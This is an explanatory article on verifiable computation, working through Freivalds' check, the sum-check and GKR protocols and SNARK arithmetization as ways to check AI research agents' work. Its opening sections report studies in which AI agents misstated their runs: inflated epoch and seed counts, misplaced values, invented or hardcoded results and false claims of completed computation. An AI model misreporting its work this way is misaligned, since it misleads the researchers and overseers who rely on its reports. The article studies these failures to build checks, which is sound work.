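# Verifiable computation and succinct proofs as checks on AI research work

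## What does it mean to prove that a machine did its work?

Verifiable computation is a branch of cryptography and complexity theory that studies how to check work done on somebody else's computer. One party runs a program on a powerful machine and hands over the output. Another party, with a much weaker machine, wants to check that the output is correct without rerunning the program or trusting whoever ran it. The theory goes back to the 1980s, when complexity theorists began to study proofs that take the form of a conversation. Since the 2010s, engineers have turned it into working software, mostly for blockchains, where thousands of computers have to accept a result that only one of them has computed. Some of these systems can take hours of computation and produce a proof of a few hundred bytes that a laptop can check in milliseconds.

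AI research now has the same problem. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Human code review is now the constraint inside the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Repeating the experiments that the code ran takes far more resources than reviewing the code.

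### Reports that did not match the runs

Readers would not need to repeat AI agents' work if the agents described it accurately. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using fifteen open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The problems were follow-ups that scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, had proposed to their own papers. For each problem, nine AI agents received the original paper, its code and data, and suitable hardware, and had no time limit. Each agent had to return a new paper with its code and logs, and the instructions explicitly required every number in the paper to trace to an entry in the logs. An AI judge graded each of the 135 submissions four times against a list of conditions, some about scientific merit and some purely about integrity.

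Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity. The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68 (one submission could fail in several ways). Six of the nine agents never passed. The best, GPT-6-Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers. Producing the submissions took 1,943 hours of running time, some of it on machines with eight high-end GPUs, so a sceptical reader could hardly have repeated all the runs.

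The count of 114 should be read with care, because a submission failed if it missed a single condition, and the judge was GPT-6-Astra, the model that ranked first. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the submissions with a judge from a different company. The new judge ranked the agents' makers in the same order but passed 12 submissions, where the original judge had passed 6. The ranking therefore held up in that sample, but the absolute failure rate depends a good deal on the judge.

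Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined the failures, and most were more mundane than fraud. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten random seeds (repeats of an experiment with different random starting points), but the agent had run nine. The team labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 results that the files did not support. Of those, 47 were real values from the wrong place: a fidelity of 0.9992 credited to the new method belonged to the baseline, and an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 appeared only as the number of seconds a step had taken. After the team corrected for how it drew the sample, such misplaced values made up about four in five of the unsupported results. The obvious automatic check, searching an agent's files for the reported number, is therefore nearly useless. It accepted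 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because they usually appeared somewhere in the files.

Agents do sometimes invent results outright, though. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three somewhat older agents write 117 computer science papers, and two of the researchers compared each paper with its code and outputs. They found mismatched results or settings in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. One Claude Code paper claimed to have evaluated 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. In one Kimi Code paper, the benchmark results were constants typed into the program, and the supposed measurements for each run were random numbers drawn around those constants. Reading the papers alone would not have exposed this. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average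 of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to a leading machine learning conference.

AI agents can sometimes catch each other's errors. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and each time the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the problem before the final draft. AI checkers have also improved quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured what share of known errors in policy evaluation papers these checkers detect, and the best rate rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. If that carries over to other fields, careless errors may soon stop being the main worry. But a benchmark detection rate is an average over the errors in that benchmark. It doesn't guarantee that the checker will catch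 an author who is trying to get a false result past it, and the reader still has to trust one AI system's opinion of another's work. Proof systems are appealing because their guarantee comes from mathematics and holds whatever the author tries.

### Three questions about a reported result

What exactly would such a guarantee cover? A reader of an experimental report has three things to worry about:

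- Was the computation run as declared?
- Was the declared computation the right one?
- Does the result mean what the report says?

Proof systems check whether a computation ran as declared. The agent that reported 320 epochs as 400 misstated what it had run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports runs that were invented outright, with two experts confirming ten responses in which a language model falsely stated as fact that it had executed a computation. No valid proof exists for a run that did not take place, so an agent that had to attach one to its claim of 400 epochs would have had to train for 400 epochs or change the claim.

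A proof that the declared computation ran does not show that it was the right computation. In a case from Lee and colleagues, an agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and that program took its list of experiments from the same script. It printed "41/41" even though four planned experiments had never run. The checking program ran correctly, so a proof of its execution would have been valid, but worthless to anyone who took "41/41" to mean that the plan was complete. A proof would also be valid for the Kimi Code program with the typed-in constants, because that program did run and produce those numbers.

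A result can fail to support a paper's conclusions even when the program was well chosen and ran correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe a Codex paper that tested one image model on one standard set of small pictures, which they judged too narrow to support broad conclusions. Proving that every figure in such a paper was computed correctly would not make its conclusions any stronger.

Misplaced numbers, the commonest fault in the hand-labelled sample, fall in between. A proof attaches to an exact formal statement, the specification, which names the program, the inputs and the output. If an agent reported the baseline's 0.9992 as the new method's and attached the baseline's proof, the proof would pass, but the specification would name the baseline, and anyone who compared it with the sentence in the paper would see the switch. Somebody has to make that comparison. Record-keeping helps here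 even without proofs: in an experiment that Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes, the agents maintained a ledger that recorded, for 1.92 million numbers in their studies, which output file each had come from. A ledger of that sort ties a number to a file, and leaves open how the file came to exist. (How much of a research claim fits into a specification at all is a harder problem.)

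### The basic terms

The **prover** does a computation and argues that it did so correctly. In AI research, the prover could be a laboratory, a cloud company or an AI agent, and nobody assumes it is honest. The **verifier** has little computing power and accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Suppose the claim is that 8,051 is not prime. The prover searches for factors and sends 83 and 97, and the verifier multiplies them to confirm that they give 8,051. This check is much quicker than the search, and it works regardless of who did the search or why.

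Most proof systems also use chance, and a well-known puzzle shows how. A prover holds two balls, one red and one green, and wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that they differ. The verifier takes one in each hand, hides them behind their back, decides by coin toss whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover says whether the balls were swapped. They repeat this twenty times.

If the balls do differ, a prover who can see colours answers correctly every time and the verifier accepts. This is **completeness**, the guarantee that an honest prover with a true claim is accepted. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of twenty correct guesses is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This is **soundness**, the guarantee that a false claim is accepted only with a stated, very small probability, which the verifier can reduce by playing more rounds.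 (Strictly, a "proof" is sound against any prover, and an "argument" only against provers that cannot break certain cryptography. Most practical systems are arguments, but people call them proofs anyway.) The verifier also never finds out which ball is red. They knew each time whether they had swapped the balls, so the answers told them only that the prover could tell the two apart. This is **zero knowledge**, the guarantee that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. With it, a company could in principle prove something about an AI model while keeping secret the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced.

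Three further tools deal with data. A **hash** function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing "320" to "400" in a training log flips about half of those bits. SHA-256's designers aimed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same fingerprint.

A **commitment** is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. A laboratory might publish a hash of its model's weights on Monday. If an auditor receives the weights on Friday and computes the same hash, the laboratory has not swapped the model in between. A bare hash does not hide data that has only a few possible values. If someone publishes the hash of a test score between 0 and 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. The usual remedy is to hash the score together with a long random string and reveal both later. A commitment makes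 later changes to the data detectable, but an agent can still commit to an invented log.

A **Merkle tree** commits to many items at once and lets the prover reveal any one of them with little extra data. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the prover hashes each entry to get its fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together and those of C and D together. It hashes the two results into a single value, the root, and publishes it. To reveal C later, the prover sends C, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The verifier recomputes the hashes from C up to the root and checks that the result matches the published value. For a log with a million entries, the prover needs to send only about twenty fingerprints with the entry, or roughly 640 bytes.

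### The baseline: re-running a random sample

These tools already allow a simple check that needs no advanced mathematics. The prover records every step of the computation and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the record. The verifier then picks some steps at random, has the prover reveal them, and re-runs each one. The prover must publish the root before the verifier picks the steps, because a prover that knew the sample in advance could do those steps properly and make up the rest.

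Suppose a fraction *f* of the steps is false. A randomly chosen step looks fine with probability 1 − *f*, so if the verifier makes *k* independent picks, the cheat escapes with probability

(1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of false steps | Chance of escape with 300 checks | Checks needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | 99.97% | about 3 million |

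The number of checks needed depends on the share of false steps and hardly at all on the length of the computation, so sampling works well against widespread faking. A program that fakes 1% of its steps passes 300 checks about one time in twenty, whether it has a hundred thousand steps or a hundred billion. Replay schemes use this idea and are good enough for some purposes.

Sampling does much worse when the fault is small. For the paper that claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine, a reader who asked for three of the ten runs at random would miss the absent one 70% of the time. A dishonest prover can confine the fault to a single step, because later steps carry the error through to the result. Suppose a program adds up a million numbers, and the prover adds an extra 500 to the running total at one step but does all the others honestly. The final sum is wrong, yet 999,999 of the million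 steps would pass inspection. The last row of the table gives about three million checks, more than there are steps, because independent picks sometimes land on the same step twice. A verifier who avoids repeats still has to re-run 950,000 steps, nearly the whole computation, to catch this prover 95% of the time. A useful proof system has to catch that one false step almost every time, with far less work for the verifier than repeating the computation.

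## How can a weak checker catch a stronger machine in error?

Matrix multiplication is one of the simplest computations that take much less work to check than to do, and neural networks spend most of their running time on it. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product AB, a machine multiplies each number in row *i* of A by the matching number in column *j* of B and adds up the results. If both matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, the product has *n*² entries and each one takes *n* multiplications, which makes *n*³ multiplications in total, or a billion when *n* = 1,000.

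### Freivalds' check

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two *n* × *n* matrices with about 3*n*² multiplications, or three million when *n* is 1,000. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a book-length survey of the field, uses it as the first example of a probabilistic proof system. The prover sends a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. The verifier picks a list of *n* random numbers, *r*, and compares C*r* with A(B*r*). To compute A(B*r*), the verifier multiplies B by *r*, which gives another list of *n* numbers, and then multiplies A by that list. Each of these steps takes only *n*² multiplications, and the verifier never has to compute AB.

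Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The verifier picks *r* = (3, 2) and computes B*r* = (27, 37), A(B*r*) = (101, 229) and C*r* = (101, 231). The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects. For a general *r* = (*r*₁, *r*₂), the second entries differ by *r*₂, so the verifier misses the error only if *r*₂ is zero.

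A prover might try to cancel one error with another, say by also changing 43 to 42. The difference then becomes *r*₂ − *r*₁, which is zero only if the two random numbers are equal. A similar argument covers any set of errors in a matrix of any size. If a row contains a wrong entry and every random number is fixed except the one that multiplies that entry, exactly one value of that number makes the row's errors cancel. The prover had to send C before the verifier picked *r*, so it could only guess that value.

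The chance that a wrong product passes depends on how many values the verifier chooses from. Proof systems draw their numbers from a **finite field**, a finite set in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work as usual. The standard example is the set of whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. With *p* = 11, 7 + 8 = 4 and 7 × 8 = 1, so dividing by 7 is the same as multiplying by 8. If the verifier picks each entry of *r* at random from a field with *p* elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is about 1% when *p* = 101. According to Thaler, practical systems often use fields with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements, which makes the probability at most about 3 in 10³⁹.

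Until recently, nobody could rule out an undiscovered method that would multiply matrices about as fast as Freivalds' check verifies them. In 1969 Volker Strassen had reduced the number of operations from about *n*³ to about *n*^2.81, and many researchers expected the limit to be *n*². Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published a proof in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, along with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had already constructed an explicit algorithm that can get arbitrarily close to that exponent. By OpenAI's lower bound, checking a large enough product takes fewer operations than any possible method of computing it, and the gap widens as the matrices grow.

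### Why one error changes almost every value

Freivalds' check works because the random list mixes all the entries of a row into one number, so a single wrong entry almost always changes the result. Polynomials can mix any kind of data in a similar way. In any field, a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* (its highest power is X^*d*) equals zero at no more than *d* points. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* therefore agree at no more than *d* points, because their difference is zero wherever they agree.

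Thaler illustrates this with the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0). Comparing them at one random position reveals the difference a third of the time. Treating the numbers as coefficients turns the lists into the polynomials 2 + X + X² and 2 + X. Their difference is X², which is zero only at X = 0. In the field with 11 elements, the polynomials therefore disagree at ten of the eleven points, so comparing them at one random point reveals the difference ten times in eleven.

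The advantage of comparing polynomials over sampling entries grows with the length of the lists. Suppose two records each have a million entries and differ in only one. Their polynomials have degree below a million, so in a field with 2¹²⁸ elements they agree at a random point with probability below 3 in 10³³. A checker that sampled entries at random would have to compare nearly all of them to be confident of finding the difference, as with the single false step in random replay.

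The **Schwartz–Zippel lemma** extends this to polynomials with several variables. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any one term, so 7*x*₁²*x*₂ + 6*x*₂⁴ has total degree 4. If two different polynomials have total degree at most *d*, and each variable is given a random value from a field F with |F| elements, the polynomials agree at that point with probability at most *d*/|F|, regardless of the number of variables.

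### The sum-check protocol

Many computations come down to a very long sum. The **sum-check protocol**, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented around 1990, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms. The terms have to be the values of a polynomial *g* at all the points where every variable is 0 or 1. With *v* variables there are 2^*v* such points, so 100 variables already put the sum out of reach of any computer. Thaler works through a case small enough to do by hand:

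*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = 2*x*₁³ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃

At the eight points from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), *g* takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, which add up to 12. Suppose the prover and verifier work in the field with 101 elements and the prover claims the total is 12.

**Round 1.** The prover leaves *x*₁ open, writes X for it, and sums *g* over the four settings of the other two variables. It sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1, to the verifier. The values at X = 0 and X = 1 should each be the sum of four of the eight terms, so the verifier checks that they add up to the claimed total of 12 (1 + 11 = 12). This doesn't establish that the polynomial is the right one, so the verifier picks a random number, say 2, and evaluates the polynomial there, getting 69. The prover now has to show that *g*(2, *x*₂, *x*₃) sums to 69 over the four settings of *x*₂ and *x*₃.

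**Round 2.** With *x*₁ fixed at 2, the prover sends the polynomial 34 + X, where X stands for *x*₂. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the required total, 34 + 35 = 69, and picks another random number, 3, for *x*₂. The claim is now that *g*(2, 3, 0) + *g*(2, 3, 1) = 37.

**Round 3.** The prover sends 16 + 5X. The verifier checks that 16 + 21 = 37 and picks 6, where this polynomial equals 46. No variables are left, so the verifier evaluates *g* once: *g*(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46. The numbers match, so the verifier accepts.

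Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 13. The honest first polynomial would fail at once, because its two values add up to 12. The prover has to send a different one, and each round then leaves it with another false claim to defend:

| Round | False polynomial | Verifier's check | Random number | Resulting claim | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 2 | 71 | 69 |
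| 2 | 35 + X | 35 + 36 = 71 | 3 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 6X | 16 + 22 = 38 | 6 | 52 | 46 |

Every check in the table passes, but the verifier then evaluates *g*(2, 3, 6) and gets 46. The prover's last polynomial gives 52, so the verifier rejects.

The cheat would have worked if the verifier's first number had been 0. The false polynomial and the true one both equal 1 there, so the prover's next claim would have been true and it could have answered honestly from then on. A cheating prover can escape only if the verifier picks a point where the false and true polynomials agree. In round 1 the polynomials have degree at most 3, so they agree at no more than three of the 101 points. In rounds 2 and 3 they have degree at most 1 and agree at no more than one point. A false total therefore survives with probability at most 5/101, or about 5%. In general, for *v* variables that each appear with degree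 at most *d*, the soundness error is at most *vd*/|F|. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the example's bound of 5/|F| is about 1.5 in 10³⁸.

Two rules are essential. One is that the verifier rejects any polynomial whose degree is too high. Without that limit, the prover could add 1 − X¹⁰⁰ to the honest first message. In this field, that term equals 1 when X = 0 and 0 at every other point. The total would then be 13, and the false polynomial would match the true one at 100 of the 101 points.

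The prover must also send each polynomial before it learns the next random number. A prover that knew the first number would be 2 could send 8X³ − X² + 4X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total, 13, and at 2 it equals 69, just as the true polynomial does. The prover could then answer every remaining round honestly, and the verifier would always accept the false total. Any way of removing the interaction has to keep the random numbers out of the prover's control.

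The 5/101 figure doesn't depend on how clever the prover is. Even a prover with unlimited computing power that knows everything about *g*, the protocol and the verifier's program can't make two different cubic polynomials agree at more than three points. Sum-check is therefore a proof in the strict sense, not an argument that rests on cryptography. The guarantee depends only on the verifier's side, which needs random numbers the prover can't predict, correct arithmetic, and a polynomial *g* that accurately describes the computation in question.

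The verifier does far less work than the prover. With 30 variables of degree at most 3, the sum has about a billion terms. The prover sends four field elements in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 120, or just under two kilobytes at 16 bytes each. The verifier does a little arithmetic on them and evaluates *g* once. The prover's work is proportional to the number of terms, and is about what adding them up would take anyway.

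However, that one evaluation of *g* can take a lot of computing. If the terms are a million unrelated numbers in a file, evaluating a polynomial built from them at a random point means reading the whole file, so the verifier might as well add up the numbers itself. Sum-check saves work when *g* has a short formula, or when each term is slow to compute.

### What an all-powerful prover could prove

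Sum-check was the decisive step in research that had begun a few years earlier. According to lecture notes from MIT, nearly all proof systems from Euclid until the mid-1980s took roughly the form of a list of formulas that follow from axioms by fixed rules. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks random questions and accepts a tiny risk of error. László Babai independently defined a version in which the prover immediately sees the verifier's coin tosses. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that hiding the coin tosses adds no real power. In sum-check, the verifier's messages are its random numbers, so the prover sees them all.

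IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that interactive proofs can settle. The verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, but the prover may have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A computer can explore every line of play while storing only the current one, so it needs little memory, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board.

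Lund and his colleagues came close to showing that the two classes are equal, and Adi Shamir completed the proof. The key idea is to turn logic into arithmetic. Suppose we want to count the assignments that make a logical formula true, where each of its *n* variables is either true (1) or false (0). We replace "not *y*" with 1 − *y*, "*y* and *z*" with *yz*, and "*y* or *z*" with *y* + *z* − *yz*. This gives a polynomial that equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false. Its sum over all 2^*n* assignments is the count, which sum-check can verify. Shamir extended the method to formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there exists", which can express every problem in PSPACE.

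**IP = PSPACE** thus means that a weak verifier can check an all-powerful prover's answer to any question in PSPACE, including who wins that game of Hex, without exploring the game. AI safety researchers later drew on this result when they proposed debates between AI systems. A verifier questioning a single prover can't check answers to questions outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory could, given enough time, work out the prover's best strategy and the verifier's verdict by itself.

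The theorem is impractical because even an honest prover must do too much work. In the protocol for counting assignments, the verifier's work is proportional to the size of the formula, but the prover's grows with 2^*n*, where *n* is the number of variables. For 100 variables that is more than 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Choosing an easier problem doesn't help because, as Thaler explains, these early protocols require turning an ordinary computation into a much larger logical formula. The prover's time then grows faster than any polynomial, even when the original program was fast. A laboratory that wants to prove something about a neural network needs a protocol whose prover does not much more work than the network itself.

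### Checking a circuit layer by layer

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, which gave a protocol with a realistic prover, one that runs in polynomial time. Theorists had long called the all-powerful prover Merlin, and "Muggles" is the Harry Potter books' word for people without magic. The protocol's verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

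The **GKR protocol**, named after its three inventors' initials, writes the computation as a circuit. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers, and the gates are arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. The prover announces the output. So that the verifier can check it without recomputing every layer, the protocol turns the claim about the output into a claim about the layer beneath, then into a claim about the next layer down, and so on down to the input, which the verifier has.

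For this to work, a claim about a layer has to cover all its gates at once. The protocol therefore encodes the values in each layer as a polynomial in which no variable appears with a power higher than 1. The earlier matrix product can serve as a layer with four gates. Label the gates (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and give them the values 19, 22, 43 and 50. The only polynomial of this kind that takes those values at those points is

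19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*.

Changing 50 to 51 turns the last term into 5*xy*. The two polynomials agree only where *x* or *y* is zero, which is 201 of the 10,201 points in the field with 101 elements. A verifier that checked one random gate would miss the error three times in four, while one that learned the polynomial's true value at a random point would miss it about one time in fifty, and almost never in a large field. Thaler warns that newcomers often confuse these two kinds of spot check. Sampling gates has the same weakness as random replay.

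Write *W*ᵢ for the polynomial that encodes layer *i*, counting down from the output. Every gate in that layer takes its inputs from two gates in the layer below, so *W*ᵢ at any point *z* is a sum over pairs of gates *b* and *c* in layer *i* + 1:

*W*ᵢ(*z*) = Σ [ add(*z*, *b*, *c*) · (*W*ᵢ₊₁(*b*) + *W*ᵢ₊₁(*c*)) + mult(*z*, *b*, *c*) · *W*ᵢ₊₁(*b*) · *W*ᵢ₊₁(*c*) ]

The polynomials "add" and "mult" describe the wiring. At gate labels, "add" equals 1 if gate *z* adds the values of gates *b* and *c*, and 0 otherwise, and "mult" does the same for multiplication. The protocol then deals with each layer in three steps:

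1. The prover has claimed a value for *W*ᵢ at one random point. The two parties run sum-check on the formula above.
2. The last step of sum-check needs the value of *W*ᵢ₊₁ at two random points. The verifier can't compute these values without evaluating the circuit, so the prover states them.
3. The verifier merges the two claims into one. It draws the line through the two points and asks for *W*ᵢ₊₁ along the whole line, which is a polynomial in one variable. It checks that this polynomial gives the stated values at the two points, then picks a random point on the line. The prover's value there is the claim for the next layer.

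At the input layer, the verifier itself evaluates the input's polynomial and compares the result with the prover's last claim. A false output can pass this check only if, at some step, a false polynomial agreed with the true one at a random point. For a circuit with *S* gates and *d* layers, the probability of this is at most proportional to *d* log *S*/|F|, however capable the prover is.

For example, a circuit with 100 layers of about 17 million (2²⁴) gates each has 1.7 billion gates. For each layer, the prover sends three field elements in each of 48 sum-check rounds and another 25 for the line. This comes to about 17,000 field elements for the whole circuit, or 270 kilobytes. The verifier's work is proportional to *n* + *d* log *S*, where *n* is the size of the input. Adding layers increases the verifier's work, but doubling the number of gates in every layer adds very little.

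The prover in the original paper was still slow. According to Thaler, its running time grew with the fourth power of the number of gates, *S*, for an important type of circuit. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to *S* log *S* in 2012, and later work made it proportional to *S*, so proving takes a constant multiple of the time needed to run the circuit.

The verifier also has to evaluate "add" and "mult" at random points. This takes very little time if the wiring follows a regular pattern, but otherwise the verifier may need as many steps as there are gates. It can do this work before it sees any input, so the work is worthwhile when the same circuit runs many times.

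### Why neural networks fit

A neural network is close to an ideal case for GKR. It may perform many billions of operations, but these are arranged in perhaps a few hundred layers, and the verifier's work grows with the number of layers. The wiring is highly regular because each layer mostly multiplies a matrix of incoming values by a matrix of weights. The same network also runs on many inputs, and Thaler describes a version of GKR in which the verifier analyzes the wiring of one copy and reuses the result for all the others.

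Matrix multiplication even has a sum-check protocol of its own, which avoids breaking the product down into separate gates. If A, B and C now stand for the polynomials that encode three matrices, and C is the product of the other two, then

C(*x*, *y*) = Σ A(*x*, *b*) · B(*b*, *y*),

where the sum runs over the labels *b* of A's columns, which are also the labels of B's rows. In the 2-by-2 example, A is 1 + 2*x* + *y* and B is 5 + 2*x* + *y*. At the random point (2, 3), the right-hand side is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, and C, which is 19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*, also equals 100.

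Freivalds' check requires the prover to send the whole product, which is wasteful in a neural network, where the product is only an intermediate result. When *n* is 4,096, the product of two *n* × *n* matrices has nearly 17 million entries. In the sum-check version, the prover sends only 36 numbers, three field elements in each of 12 rounds. The prover can multiply the matrices by any method, and the proof then takes only about *n*² more steps. Thaler writes that in practice this proof slows the prover by a fraction of a percent, while the gate-by-gate method makes it many times slower.

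Other parts of a network are harder to express in field arithmetic. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which no low-degree polynomial does. Networks also use rounded decimals, while field arithmetic is exact, so someone has to convert the model to whole numbers and decide how to handle the rounding.

Another difficulty is that the conversation convinces only the verifier who took part in it. Anyone who reads the transcript later has to trust that the verifier chose its numbers at random, since a prover and verifier working together could fake a flawless proof that the sum in the earlier example is 13. The verifier must also evaluate the input's polynomial, and for a neural network the input includes the weights. A company would have to hand over its model, and the verifier would have to read all of it, possibly billions of numbers. Sum-check alone provides neither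 zero knowledge nor proofs shorter than the prover's secret data (ZKProof, 2020), but researchers have obtained both by combining it with cryptographic commitments.

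## How does the exchange become one short proof?

A **SNARK** (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is one short message that anyone can check quickly, without contacting the prover or reading all its data. Suppose a laboratory has published a hash of its model's weights and wants to prove something about them. Proving that a file with that hash exists would show little, because one almost certainly does. The laboratory has to show that it holds such a file, which is why the argument must be "of knowledge". Thaler makes the same point about passwords.

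*Diving DEEP FRI in the STARK world*, a tutorial from the software company LambdaClass, illustrates the construction with a tiny program that starts with 3 and repeatedly squares the result. The arithmetic is in the field with 17 elements, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Three squarings therefore give 9, then 13 (the remainder of 81), then 16 (the remainder of 169). Suppose a prover wants to convince others that the output is 16.

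### From a program to equations

The prover first writes down the machine's state after every step. This record is called the execution trace, and here it is the list 3, 9, 13, 16. **Arithmetization** means rewriting the claim "this trace is correct" as equations over a finite field. The cryptographer David Wong sorts the equations by what they restrict. Some fix the input (the first value is 3), some fix the output (the last value is 16), and the rest apply to every pair of neighbouring rows (each value is the square of the one before). A program with a billion squarings would use the same kinds of equation over more rows.

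This format, the algebraic intermediate representation (AIR), suits programs that repeat the same step. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), which describes a circuit. In an R1CS, each equation sets the product of two weighted sums of values equal to a third weighted sum, so a circuit can have a different equation for every multiplication.

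Equations can also handle operations that aren't arithmetic, if the prover supplies some extra values. For example, many neural networks have a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let *v* be a whole number from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. The prover writes *v* + 2³¹ in binary and adds its 32 digits to the trace. For each digit *b*, the equation *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 forces it to be 0 or 1, and another equation forces the digits to represent *v* + 2³¹. The leading digit is 1 exactly when *v* is not negative, so a final equation sets the result equal to that digit times *v*. The step therefore needs 34 equations, though a processor can do it in one or two instructions, which is one reason why proving a computation takes so much more computation than running it.

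### From equations to polynomials

Checking every equation would take as long as running the program, so the prover packs the trace into one polynomial. It labels the four rows 1, 13, 16 and 4. These are successive powers of 13 in this field, so multiplying a label by 13 gives the label of the next row. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 takes the values 3, 9, 13 and 16 at those labels:

*t*(*x*) = 13*x*³ + 2*x*² + 16*x* + 6

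The squaring rule now says that *t*(13*x*) − *t*(*x*)² is zero at the labels 1, 13 and 16. (The last row has no successor.) A polynomial that is zero at a point *a* is divisible by *x* − *a*, so the rule holds for the whole trace exactly when some polynomial *Q* satisfies

*t*(13*x*) − *t*(*x*)² = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 13)(*x* − 16) · *Q*(*x*).

Here *Q* is *x*³ + 12*x*² + 9*x* + 16. For the input, *t*(*x*) − 3 must likewise be divisible by *x* − 1, and for the output, *t*(*x*) − 16 must be divisible by *x* − 4.

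A verifier can test the equation at a single random point. At *x* = 8, *t*(8) is 16 and *t*(13 · 8) = *t*(2) is 14, so the left side is 14 − 256, which is 13 in this field. On the right, the three brackets multiply to 8 and *Q*(8) is 8, so the product is 64, which is also 13 in this field.

Suppose the prover claims that the output is 15 and uses the trace 3, 9, 13, 15. The squaring rule fails at the label 16, where the right side is zero for every *Q*, so the two sides must be different polynomials. Both have degree at most 6, so they can agree at no more than six points. Six points out of 17 is poor protection, but for a trace with a million rows in a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, a false trace passes with probability below 1 in 10³².

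### Proofs that a few random reads can check

The verifier still has to get the values of *t* and *Q* from somewhere. The prover can write out each polynomial's values at more points than the degree requires. For *t*, LambdaClass uses eight points, none of them row labels:

| Point | 3 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trace (3, 9, 13, 16) | 15 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
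| False trace (3, 9, 13, 15) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 16 | 7 | 14 |

One wrong number in the trace changed all eight values. Any two different polynomials of degree at most 3 must differ in at least five of the eight values.

Encodings like this are used to prove the **PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem** of 1992. According to the theorem, any statement with a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time also has a longer proof that a verifier can check by reading a few bits at random positions, and the number of bits stays fixed however long the proof is. If the statement is false, every purported proof fails the check at least half the time, so *k* independent repetitions cut the chance of accepting it to at most 2^−*k*.

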